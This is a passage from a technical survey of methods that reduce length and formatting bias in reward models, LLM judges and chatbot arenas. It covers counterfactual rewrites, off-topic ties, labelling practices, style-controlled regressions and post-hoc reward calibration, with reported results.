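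Factual questions are an exception. Accuracy on them rose from 36.4% to 46.1% on RewardBench 2, where the model picks the best of four answers and guessing gives 25%. Many of the altered-content pairs swapped one fact for another, which may have taught the model something about facts. Accuracy on mathematics fell from 35.0% to 24.4%.

The policy result is better than these scores suggest. Before any reinforcement learning, the starting policy won 25.7% of comparisons, and its answers were as long as the original policy's. Uninformative reward scores would probably have left its win rate and answer length unchanged. Instead, answers became 45% shorter and won slightly more often. A second retrained model gave similar results, with a length-controlled win rate of 36.06%, although the paper's tables are inconsistent about which model got which score.

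Brevity alone doesn't explain the wins, since the answers from ODIN's policy were just as short and did far worse. That comparison is imperfect because Kim and colleagues trained ODIN's policy with different software and settings. The retrained reward model presumably detects some differences among a policy's own answers that the benchmarks don't measure.

Most of the 18-point gain in the length-controlled win rate reflects shorter responses, because the ordinary win rate rose by only four points. When Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, the ordinary win rate rose by about one point each time. Readers benefit from getting the same quality in half the text, but this is weak evidence that the reward model scores content more accurately.

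### Ties between responses to another prompt

To change a response's style by rewriting it, a builder must know which style to change. A builder can also create ties without rewriting, by taking two responses to one prompt and attaching them to a different prompt. Neither response answers the new prompt, so neither deserves a higher score, whatever its style.

An experiment by Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, suggests why this might help. They trained six reward models on OpenAssistant, a public set of ranked conversations, and then replaced every test prompt with the words "empty prompt" or with another prompt chosen at random. The reward models still ranked over 85% of pairs the same way, and their accuracy stayed near 60%. Always picking the longer response would also have scored about 60%. Some consistency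 is reasonable, because bad grammar is visible without the prompt, but these models clearly made little use of the prompt.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, turned the idea into a set of labelling rules. They shuffle the dataset twice, so that each prompt comes with its own two responses and four from other prompts. These six responses make 15 possible pairs:

- In the original pair, the original winner still wins.
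- In the eight pairs with one on-topic response, the on-topic response wins, even if it lost its original comparison.
- The six pairs with no on-topic response are ties.

Singhal and colleagues had already labelled off-topic responses as worse. Adding ties directly discourages the reward model from rewarding style. If its score is topic fit plus b times style, the loss on a tied pair is lowest at b = 0, because both responses fit the topic equally poorly. The eight mixed pairs also help. Their winners include as many originally rejected responses as chosen ones, so the features typical of chosen responses don't predict the label.

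RRM targets features whose effect doesn't depend on the prompt. This helps with lists, because a reward model can still learn to prefer them only when the user asks for steps. But some real qualities can also be judged without the prompt. An answer that misstates the boiling point of water is worse than a correct one under almost any prompt, yet the tie rule treats them as equal whenever the prompt is about something else. Enough such ties could make a reward model less sensitive to errors.

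Liu and colleagues offer a proof that training on the combined data removes any causal effect of such features on the label. That conclusion holds for the labels their rules assign, but the original pairs keep their old labels. If labellers chose responses for their length, that effect remains in the data, and the ties counteract it without removing it.

On a Gemma 2 9B model that compares two responses directly, RRM raised RewardBench accuracy from 80.61% to 84.15%. Liu and colleagues also used the ordinary and the RRM-trained reward models to train policies with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a set of everyday instructions, the length-controlled win rate was 33.46% for the policy trained with the ordinary reward model and 52.49% for the one trained with the RRM model. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), which trains reward models on examples designed to fool them, also reports that pairing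 responses across prompts is effective.

### Crome and unnamed style features

Crome, a method from Srivastava and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses the rewrites described earlier, which upgrade or degrade an answer on one quality attribute at a time. Gemini 2.0 Flash lists five of these attributes for each prompt, such as accuracy and completeness, and writes the new versions. Crome also attaches the original and rewritten pairs to unrelated prompts and labels them as ties, since both answers are then off-topic. After filtering, the training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original.

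Srivastava and colleagues say this makes a reward model robust without anyone having to name the style features it should ignore. They trained models on UltraFeedback and tested them on RewardBench and on reWordBench, which alters RewardBench's text in ways meant to preserve its meaning. The table shows accuracy in percent for reward models built on Gemma 2 9B. Pairwise models read both responses together, while the others score each response separately.

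| Training data | RewardBench, pairwise | reWordBench, pairwise | RewardBench, separate scores | reWordBench, separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 81.2 | 60.0 | 79.1 | 61.5 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 64.7 | 83.5 | 65.7 |
| Crome | 87.8 | 72.7 | 85.5 | 69.8 |
| Crome with Gemma 3 27B as rewriter | 85.2 | 67.9 | not tested | not tested |

The models trained with Gemini's rewrites, with RRM or on the original pairs all scored between 74% and 75.2% on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, so an ordinary test would not have shown the differences between them. In best-of-N selection with 4 candidates per prompt, a GPT-4 judge preferred Crome's picks to the ordinary pairwise model's by 28% to 14%, with the rest tied. With 32 candidates the result was 45% to 22%, still about two to one.

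These results are good evidence that Crome produces better reward models, but weaker evidence that it makes them ignore style. Across three base models and both ways of scoring, Crome beat RRM on safety prompts in all six comparisons, by 6.5 to 12.4 points. On RewardBench's hard chat category, which includes deliberately misleading answers, it beat RRM in only three of the six. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning more about quality.

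The rewriter's ability also matters. When the weaker Gemma 3 27B replaced Gemini as the rewriter, Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6 on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. Many of reWordBench's changes, such as typos and extra quotation marks, affect both responses alike. They test whether harmless noise changes a ranking, not whether the reward model prefers the longer or more formatted answer.

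Off-topic ties also leave a loophole. Suppose a reward model scores a response as

r = relevance × (quality + b × style),

where relevance is 0 for an off-topic response and 1 for an on-topic one. Every off-topic tie then has a score difference of zero for any value of b, so these ties put no pressure on b. The reward model can keep its preference for bullet points and apply it only to answers that address the prompt. Srivastava and colleagues describe their ties in much the same way, saying they teach that bullet points deserve a reward only when the content is relevant. For a user reading on-topic answers, the bias would remain.

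Their comparison of different kinds of tie is consistent with this concern. One alternative rewrites the rejected answer to match the chosen one in quality but keeps the rejected answer's style, then labels the two as tied under the original prompt. These on-topic ties gave the best results on reWordBench, while off-topic ties did best on RewardBench. Every version with ties beat the version with only upgrades and degradations.

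The theoretical argument for ignoring unnamed features also has a gap. It assumes that changing a quality attribute never changes style, but another diagram in the paper shows some style features changing along with quality, as when a more complete answer is also longer. Under the assumption, style never differs within a rewritten pair, so a fitting method that prefers small weights gives style no weight. The error then grows only with the logarithm of the number of style features, so even thousands of them would matter little.

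Someone still has to decide what counts as style. In the paper's worked example, a user asks for a table of two causes of global warming, and Gemini's quality attributes include format, with 15% of the importance, and conciseness, with 10%. Both make sense for that request, but when Gemini upgrades an answer's format, the reward model learns to favour better formatting. If a language model writes the list, its output therefore determines which features are controlled. A builder should read the lists and remove any attribute that the label isn't meant to record.

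### One response under two prompts

Ties would be the wrong label when the user asks for a particular length. Cai and colleagues therefore try to separate length from quality instead of suppressing it. They keep the response fixed and compare two prompts. For a response y, the probability that it suits prompt x₁ better than prompt x₂ is

P(x₁ preferred to x₂ given y) = σ(r(x₁, y) − r(x₂, y)).

Suppose the chosen response to a question has 220 words and the rejected response has 80. If the prompt becomes the question plus "answer in under 100 words", the chosen response violates the instruction and should score lower than it did under the original prompt. The rejected response should score higher than before because it meets the limit. A program can add these instructions without using a language model to rewrite anything.

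Both sides of each comparison contain the same text, so the effects of its tone, formatting and generator cancel completely, which no rewrite achieves. A fixed bonus for length also cancels. If the score is a × quality + b × length + c × fit to the length instruction, the new comparisons train only c. They train the reward model to favor responses that follow length instructions, but they don't directly lower b, and the original pairs, which the method also uses, can still raise it. Any reduction in length bias must be indirect, perhaps because the network learns to represent length separately from quality.

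To measure length bias, Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each test pair twice, once with the chosen response longer and once with it shorter, while keeping the meaning similar. Most of the ordinary reward models scored below 60% on this balanced set. Cai and colleagues report that their method scored higher than ordinary training and ODIN across several model families. The DPO version also had the highest win rates for quality and gave shorter answers than the alternatives. The indirect route therefore seems to work, though the reason isn't clear from the argument above.

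### Quality that the rewrites never change

When rewrites change only some of the qualities that matter, a reward model can learn to ignore the others. Joshi and He analyze this problem in a linear model where the genuine features and the spurious ones are equally informative overall. Editing only some of the genuine features produces a worse model than no editing if the edited ones carry less than (1 + √13)/6, or about 77%, of the genuine signal. The exact threshold depends on their simplifying assumptions, but such a high value suggests that rewriting only one attribute, such as factual accuracy, is risky.

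Mixing in ordinary data seems to limit how much training on one type of edit lowers accuracy on others. Training on insertions sharply lowered accuracy on negations in Joshi and He's natural language inference tests, where every training example belonged to an edited pair. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, they replaced only 683 of 9,427 examples with edited ones. Training on negation edits then lowered accuracy on word substitutions only slightly, from 65.8% to 63.2%, and training on word substitutions raised accuracy on changed numbers from 61.0% to 70.8%. The two tasks differ in other ways, so the proportion of edited data may not fully explain the results.

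Variety in the edits also helps. When Joshi and He included more kinds of edit in a training set of the same size, accuracy on a separate inference dataset rose. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* found that the benefit of adding rewrites to a small dataset was associated with a greater variety of word sequences.

Rewriting can also strengthen existing shortcuts or create new ones. Joshi and He found that crowd workers' rewrites strengthened an existing link between negation words and the "contradiction" label. Similarly, if a language model makes responses less accurate mainly by changing names and dates, a reward model trained on those rewrites could learn to penalize wrong dates but miss faulty reasoning.

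Crome reduces these risks by varying five attributes and keeping the original pairs, which make up a little over a quarter of its final training set. Other qualities vary mainly in those original pairs, which is a good reason to keep them. Joshi and He's experiment also suggests a way to test any set of rewrites. The builder can leave one kind of edit, such as faulty reasoning, out of the reward model's training and check whether the model ranks pairs with that edit at least as well as a model trained only on the original data.

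## Collecting labels that judge substance

Balancing pairs by length works only if the labeller ignores length. Suppose a labeller gives the better response two points and the longer response one point. In a perfectly balanced set, this labeller picks the better response 95% of the time when it is longer and 73% of the time when it is shorter. The Bradley-Terry weights that best fit these labels are 2 for quality and 1 for length, so the reward model reproduces the labeller's bias exactly, and balancing the pairs only makes that bias easier to learn.

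Matching responses on length avoids this bias, but nobody can match them on everything a labeller might notice, so the builder also has to change how people or models label them.

### What people say they value and what they reward

Chen and colleagues measured how closely style is associated with human ratings in PRISM. Up to four models answered each participant's opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The researchers compared only answers to the same message, and controlled for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen. The table covers some of the twelve features they measured and shows the change in rating points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each.

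| Feature | Rating points |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Caution phrases | +0.05 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.14 |

Length had the strongest association of all, but some of it may be justified, because the median answer had only 57 words and at that size a longer answer often contains more information. Nobody checked the answers for accuracy. In later turns, where participants compared two samples from one model, the figure for length fell to 1.84.

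Before the conversations, participants rated how important various attributes were to them. Helpfulness (89.6 out of 100) and factuality (88.7) scored highest. The survey did not cover length or formatting. Participants who considered an attribute more important did not clearly reward the text feature meant to represent it more than others did, but they gave higher ratings to models that other participants perceived as strong on that attribute.

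People's stated priorities do carry over into their ratings, but through their perceptions of the answers, which correlate with style. Participants saw longer answers as more factual and answers with lists as more helpful, so someone who sincerely wants to reward factuality may end up rewarding length. The study found no link between stated priorities and text features, but this is weak evidence that people misjudge themselves because the features were crude. The one for factuality counted numbers and capitalized words.

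### Confident answers and missed errors

An older experiment gives more direct evidence, because the researchers changed the style themselves. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers marked factual errors, and the three researchers carefully checked a sample. The table shows the percentage of answers, excluding refusals, marked as having a factual error.

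| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2 | 24.6 |

Crowdworkers marked errors three times as often in cautious answers as in authoritative ones, while the researchers found errors half as often in cautious answers. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers knew what they were testing and checked at most about 60 answers per instruction, so the difference between their two figures is imprecise. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for these limitations to explain.

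The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 per pair, and their median pay was just over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. Telling raters to check facts achieves little if the pay doesn't cover the time it takes.

### Judges that change their verdict with the format

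Language models used as judges have a similar weakness. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) took 23 answers containing a numbered list and inserted a reworded copy of the list before the original. The judges sometimes preferred the padded answer, though GPT-4 did so much less often than the others. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which tests for 12 types of bias, finds that strong newer judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet are still highly susceptible to several of them.

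Both studies began with a list of suspected biases. *Auditing the Judge*, a November 2026 preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, derives its list from human choices:

1. Collect cases in which the judge disagrees with people, and search them for features that could explain the disagreement.
2. Take cases in which the judge agrees with people, change one of those features, and count how often the judge's choice changes.
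3. Use a regression to estimate how far each feature shifts the judge, and remove that amount from its judgments. The judge itself needs no retraining.

EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* describes a search covering 1,830 disagreements from five public preference datasets. Rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed 28.6% of judgments on average. A focus on implementation reversed 19.6%, a professional tone 15.4%, jargon 8.3% and a narrative structure 7.9%. GPT-4o reversed its judgment in 39.4% of the list rewrites. In separate held-out cases, it did so in 36.6% of tests that changed the length.

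Some reversals are justified, since a *comprehensive* list may cover points that the original left out, and advice on implementation is arguably substance. Judges also reverse some choices when the same comparison is repeated, which is why *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) runs the same comparisons up to 50 times. If a judge reversed 10% of its choices on repetition alone, a reversal rate of 39.4% would overstate the effect of the list.

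*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports a narrower test of GPT-4o and four other judges. Each pair presented the same content in Markdown and in plain prose, and the judges could answer "tie", which was the correct answer. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose Markdown minus the share in which it chose prose. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B, but only 0.10 for GPT-4o. If Markdown itself has little effect on GPT-4o's choices, many of its reversals in the other study probably came from changes in content or organization, or from chance.

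The regression in *Auditing the Judge* corrected about 31.8% of the shifts that the researchers attributed to bias. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes adjusting the judge's stated confidence instead. If a judge is 90% confident in answers from its own model family but people prefer those answers only 70% of the time, the adjustment lowers that confidence. The method corrects many groups of pairs at once, including groups that nobody has named.

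Both remedies treat human preference as the standard. That makes sense for Markdown if people care less about it than judges do. It would not help with confident falsehoods, because a judge corrected to match the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study would become more trusting of an authoritative tone.

### Written rules, separate ratings and reasons

The cheapest remedy is to tell raters what to reward. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, published the rules they gave their annotators, who had to rank responses by four criteria in a fixed order:

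1. Following the prompt's instructions, including any format it asks for.
2. Correctness, with an internet search when unsure.
3. Formatting.
4. Clarity, with a penalty for unnecessary length.

The order keeps formatting from outweighing a factual error, and a requested table counts as substance. But formatting can still decide the label when the responses are otherwise equal. Annotators could call a response "slightly better" only if the two didn't differ in instruction-following or correctness, and a third of the pairs received a slight preference. If annotators followed the rules, most of those labels record formatting, clarity or length. A builder who wants labels for correctness alone could turn the slight preferences into ties.

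Wang and colleagues also tried multiplying each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3, which gives slight preferences the least weight. RewardBench accuracy rose from 91.5% to 92.7%. They didn't test whether this made the reward model less sensitive to style.

Raters have trouble separating attributes, and a flaw in one seems to lower their ratings of others, so rating each attribute separately may not keep style out of the score for correctness. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different prompt. The workers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in it, even though they had been instructed to judge facts regardless of the request.

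Making raters look for errors before they give an overall score is more promising. In the same study, overall scores from people who had just filled in an error checklist tracked almost every type of error more closely than scores from people who hadn't. But a checklist can't help with errors that raters don't notice.

Raters' written reasons are poor evidence that style did not affect their choices. In HelpSteer2-Preference, only 5.9% of the reasons mentioned qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that their guidance worked. In PRISM, however, the reasons participants reported were associated with how they perceived the answer (0.55, standardized) but hardly with its measured length (0.045 before accounting for perception). A rater swayed by length will probably believe that the answer was "more informative" and give that as the reason.

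Training on the reasons didn't help either. A reward model that learned to write a reason before naming the winner scored 88.1% on RewardBench, against 90.0% for one that learned only to name the winner. The training set had fewer than 7,000 pairs and the reasons had no fixed format, so more structured reasons might work better. For now the reasons are most useful for auditing, because another person can check a reason that names a specific false claim.

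### Ties and swapped order

A rater who must choose between two equally good responses can only choose by style or at random. Suppose 30% of pairs are equal in substance and raters pick the longer response in 70% of those. If the longer response wins exactly half of the other pairs, it wins 56% overall, the same imbalance as in WebGPT. Allowing ties would remove this imbalance without affecting pairs where one response is better.

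Wang and colleagues did not allow ties, so that annotators would look closely at small differences. They collected three to five judgments for most pairs and then discarded the 22% whose average rounded to zero, which removed many near-ties. This filter doesn't remove pairs where all the annotators favor the same style, because their judgments agree.

Letting language-model judges call a tie is not enough, since Soumik's judges had that option and still chose Markdown. Soumik also compared several ways of prompting the judges. The table shows the average percent agreement with the reference labels across all five judges for each one. MT-Bench contains ordinary human preferences, including ties. In each LLMBar pair, one response is clearly better and the other is superficially attractive.

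| Method | MT-Bench | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 63.5 | 75.5 |
| Scores on five criteria | 64.5 | 74.1 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the verdict | 65.7 | 80.1 |
| Both orders, with a tie if the verdicts differ | 65.6 | 69.4 |
| Criteria, reasoning and both orders | 68.2 | 70.9 |

Scoring separate criteria made little difference on average. Reasoning helped most when attractive style conflicts with substance, though much of that gain came from Claude Sonnet 4. Reasoning also reduced the preference for Markdown the most, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but most of the bias remained.

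Swapping the order changed the Markdown bias by at most 0.06. It can't do much more, because a judge that prefers Markdown will choose it in either position. A builder who keeps only verdicts that stay the same after the swap will therefore keep the ones driven by style, and may trust them more because they are consistent. These judges had almost no preference for either position before the swap. The swap lowered agreement on LLMBar because it turned correct verdicts into ties. Training on those ties would teach a reward model to score a good and a bad response equally, so it is safer to discard pairs with conflicting verdicts.

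The combined method agreed best with people on MT-Bench but raised Claude's Markdown bias to 0.73, so agreement with human preferences does not measure resistance to style.

### Putting both responses into one format

Soumik recommends removing formatting differences before judging, but didn't test this. For layout, a program converts both responses to the same format, the judge compares the converted versions, and the builder attaches the label to the originals. The reward model then trains on responses in their real styles, with labels that the original layout couldn't influence. If better responses also tend to have more lists, lists will still correlate with quality in the data, so the pairs need balancing as well.

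Controlling for tone and wording requires a language model to rewrite both responses, and any unintended change it makes can affect the label. Removing the confident tone from both might help annotators catch the kind of errors that Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed, but the rewrite has to keep hedges that express real uncertainty.

Converting responses to plain prose hides a difference in usefulness when the layout helps the reader. Suppose a user asks how three phones compare on price, weight, battery life and screen size. One response puts the twelve figures in a table and the other puts them in a paragraph. The two look equally good as plain prose, but the user would rightly prefer the table. Layout also matters for numbered steps that someone follows while repairing a bicycle, and for a safety warning placed at the top instead of in the middle. In Python code, indentation determines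 what the program does, so removing it can break a correct answer. Responses to prompts that request a format should not be converted.

The human evidence on how much layout matters is mixed. Two annotators chose Markdown over identical prose 57% of the time in 30 of Soumik's pairs, which is barely distinguishable from an even split. People usually chose lists in Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs, but those rewrites reorganized the answer as well as adding symbols, and people may have liked the reorganization.

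A builder can measure what the conversion removes by having raters judge a sample of pairs before and after it. If 70% of raters choose the response with a table before conversion and 50% choose it after, the layout accounts for 20 percentage points. To learn whether the table is useful or just looks better, raters could use the answers for a task, such as finding the lightest phone under a time limit. If the table makes them faster or more accurate, the label should favor the table.

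### Who labels which responses

An answer key or unit test is the best labeller where one exists, because writing style doesn't affect its result. However, it checks only correctness, and most chat prompts have no key. Experts can label some of the rest. In Hosking and colleagues' study, the researchers caught far more errors than the crowdworkers did, but the comparison doesn't separate expertise from time and care. Paying ordinary raters to spend ten minutes on each answer might close much of the gap. A builder with a small budget could send experts only the pairs in which the more confident or better formatted response was preferred.

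How the builder assigns responses to raters also matters. If one group rates all the styled answers and happens to be five points more generous, style will seem to be worth five points. Blocking by rater prevents this by giving every group every condition, without showing anyone the same question twice:

| Raters | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Right, plain | Right, styled | Wrong, plain | Wrong, styled |
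| Group 2 | Right, styled | Wrong, plain | Wrong, styled | Right, plain |
| Group 3 | Wrong, plain | Wrong, styled | Right, plain | Right, styled |
| Group 4 | Wrong, styled | Right, plain | Right, styled | Wrong, plain |

How generously each group rates and how hard each question is now affect all four conditions equally. The average rating of styled answers minus that of plain answers shows how much raters favor style on average, and the same difference for wrong answers alone shows whether style hides errors.

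A rater's generosity doesn't affect which of two responses they choose, but their taste in style does, and tastes vary. In PRISM, the average weight on length was 0.23, and Chen and colleagues estimate that individual participants' weights had a standard deviation of 0.17 on the same scale. If the raters who like length most label all the medical questions, the reward model may learn that medical answers should be long. Spreading each type of prompt across many raters avoids this.

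Blocking doesn't remove a taste that all the raters share. It is also hard to find and drop the most biased raters, because a handful of ratings per person is enough to estimate the average bias of the pool but not to tell which raters have it. With a median of six conversations per person, estimates of a participant's feature weights from one half of the conversations had almost no correlation with those from the other half (0.021 on average). In simulations with twice as much real variation between people, the correlation still didn't exceed 0.133.

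## Correcting for style statistically when the data cannot be rebuilt

A builder who cannot afford to collect new votes can keep the existing ones and correct for style afterwards. They can either estimate how much style influenced the votes or adjust the scores of a reward model trained on them.

### Adding style differences to the regression

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to its votes, with one score for each generator instead of one for each response. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the site's operators added style to this regression:

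P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + ...)

Here β_A is the rating of generator A, each z is the difference between the two responses in one style feature, and each γ is the weight on that feature. The operators fit all the ratings and weights together, then rank the generators by β alone. They compute each difference as

z = (feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

and then normalize it. Dividing by the sum makes 20 tokens against 40 a large difference and 500 against 520 a small one.

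A small worked example has two generators, A and B, and one feature, z, which is 1 when A's response is longer and −1 when B's is.

| | Votes | A wins | Log-odds of A winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's response is longer | 900 | 720 (80%) | ln 4 = 1.39 |
| B's response is longer | 100 | 50 (50%) | 0 |

Let β be the difference between the two ratings. The first row gives β + γ = 1.39 and the second gives β − γ = 0, so β and γ are both 0.69. A's raw win rate is 77%, but it would be σ(0.69), or 67%, if the responses were of equal length.

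Those ten points are bias only if voters were swayed by length itself. If they were swayed by fuller content, 77% is the fairer figure. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better.

Length had by far the largest weight on Chatbot Arena, 0.249, so one normalized unit of extra length raised the odds of winning by about 28%. Lists, headers and bold text had weights between 0.019 and 0.031. When LMSYS left length out, the weight on lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because longer answers tend to contain more lists. Controlling for all four features moved Grok 2 mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

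### Length-controlled win rates

The same idea works when the voter is a language model. AlpacaEval has a GPT-4 judge compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) fits a regression to the judge's choices with three terms: one for the model, one for the difference in length, and one for how hard the instruction is for the baseline. The length term levels off, so very large differences count for little more than large ones. Setting the length difference to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

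The correction made the benchmark much harder to game. When the researchers asked the baseline model for concise or detailed answers, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena also rose, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though a gain that size could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Correlation with the Arena is also an odd test of whether a length preference is gone, since the Arena's voters prefer longer responses too. The gain suggests that GPT-4's preference was stronger than theirs.

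Dubois and colleagues also attacked their own method. They cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. This nearly useless model had a raw win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled rate of 25.9%. Because all the short answers were bad and all the long ones good, the regression attributed the failures to length. Adding a penalty on large length weights reduced the rate to 12.2%. Averaging the win rate over longer and shorter answers separately, the equivalent of blocking in evaluation, did much worse. The attack gained 40.8 points under that method because one of the groups had hardly any answers left.

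### What the adjustment removed in a French arena

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied style control to Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They had about 137,000 votes on 116 models and counted only the text that a voter could see when voting. The table shows the percentage increase in the odds of winning for a difference of one standard deviation in each formatting feature. All the estimates control for which model wrote each response.

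| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language features too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 27.0 | 19.0 | 11.0 |
| Headers | 22.3 | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| Lists | 16.8 | 6.6 | 1.7 |
| Emoji | 8.8 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Code blocks | 4.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

None of the columns gives the effect of adding a feature to an otherwise unchanged answer, because the features occur together and the regression can only divide up what they share. A builder should at least keep the terms for the generators. Without them, the last estimate for bold text would be 29.1% instead of 11.0%, because the models that use a lot of bold also differ in other ways.

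The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more. With only formatting controlled, the changes in the models' ratings had a correlation of −0.98 with how heavily each model formats its answers. The regression lowers each model's rating roughly in proportion to its average formatting, so the correlation would be close to −1 whether voters favored formatting for its own sake or the better models simply organize their answers better. It is therefore not strong evidence that the adjustment removed a bias. Zilinskas and colleagues write that the correlation confirms that the adjustment operates as designed, and that the right explanation can't be determined from the votes.

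They compared the rankings with benchmarks that don't depend on votes. If the adjustment had removed mostly bias, the adjusted ranking should have agreed better with these measures of capability than the raw ranking did, but it didn't. For the 38 models that also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after controlling for formatting and 0.635 after controlling for everything. Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks they tried and slightly raised agreement with four versions of a ranking from another arena, but none of these changes was statistically clear.

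This check leaves out some of the biggest changes in rank. On the site's live leaderboard in July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. That looks right to anyone who already thinks GPT-5.3 is the better model, but neither model is among the 38 checked. Even a clearer result might not have settled the question, since a well-organized answer can be more useful even if the model that wrote it is no better at mathematics. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings and running experiments that vary the formatting while keeping the content fixed.

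A smaller study of medical questions shows how imprecise a regression's estimates can be with few votes. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MedArena*, collected 1,571 preferences from clinicians on 12 models. Ratings with and without style control had a correlation of 0.96, and the researchers conclude that length contributes little once other features are in the regression. But the 95% interval for the weight on length runs from −0.07 to 0.32, which includes the 0.249 that LMSYS found on a similarly constructed scale. Bold text had a weight of +0.63 and lists −0.40. Clinicians may really dislike lists, but bold text and lists usually appear together, so the opposite signs can also come from the regression failing to separate their effects. The paper is also inconsistent about which model leads after the adjustment, with Gemini 2.5 Pro first in the text but GPT-4o first in the supplementary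 table, which omits Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### From rankings to reward models

These regressions correct the ratings of generators, and a reward model has to score single responses. The obvious extension is to put the style term into the reward model's loss,

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + γz),

where z is now the chosen response's style minus the rejected one's, and then to use r alone. This runs into a difficulty that the arenas don't have. A generator's rating is one number, so it can't rise and fall with the length of each response. A neural network reads the whole response and can work out its length, so if r and γ are trained together, nothing determines how much of the length effect ends up in r. The builder has to fix γ beforehand or add something to the loss that keeps length out of r.

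*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) takes the second route. The reward model has two final layers on top of the same network, one producing a quality score q and the other a length score l. Training combines three losses:

- the Bradley-Terry loss, computed on the sum q + l
- |corr(q, length)| − corr(l, length), which pushes the correlation between quality score and length toward zero and the correlation between length score and length toward one
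- |w_q · w_l|, where w_q and w_l are the weights of the two final layers, which pushes the layers to read different directions in the network's internal representation.

After training, the developer throws the length score away.

On OpenAssistant conversations, the correlation between the quality score and length was −0.03, and accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Eight students compared policies whose answers were about equally long and preferred those trained with ODIN to those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

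Despite its near-zero correlation with length, ODIN still favored the longer response more often than people did. Compared with the ordinary model, its accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% on test pairs where people had chosen the longer response, and rose from 39.3% to 45.4% where they had chosen the shorter one. People had chosen the longer response in 66% of the pairs. These figures imply that the ordinary model scored the longer response higher in about 78% of pairs and ODIN in about 73%. The likely reason is that the loss computes the correlation across a batch of different prompts, separately for chosen and rejected responses, and never compares the lengths of two responses to the same prompt.

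### Subtracting a fitted curve

A developer who has only a finished reward model can correct its scores without training anything. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat each reward as true quality plus a bias that depends only on length. They plot the rewards of many responses against length and fit a smooth curve f, using a method that gives nearby points more weight and outliers less. The corrected difference between two responses is

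r(A) − r(B) − [f(length of A) − f(length of B)].

Suppose a 300-word answer scores 2.0 and a 100-word answer scores 1.7, and the curve is at 1.6 for 300 words and 1.0 for 100 words. The longer answer scores 0.3 higher, but answers of those lengths usually differ by 0.6, so after the correction the shorter answer is ahead by 0.3.

Huang and colleagues corrected the scores of 33 reward models on RewardBench with a curve fitted to response length. This reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.293 to 0.023. Subtracting a fixed amount per character reduced it only to 0.209, because reward models use different scales and no single penalty suits them all. Applying the fixed penalty first and then the curve raised accuracy by 3.11 points on average, and the worst loss for any model was about a point. Fitting the curve to 300,000 responses takes 30 seconds on one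 processor. A curve fitted to counts of headers, lists and bold text also raised accuracy, by 1.86 points.

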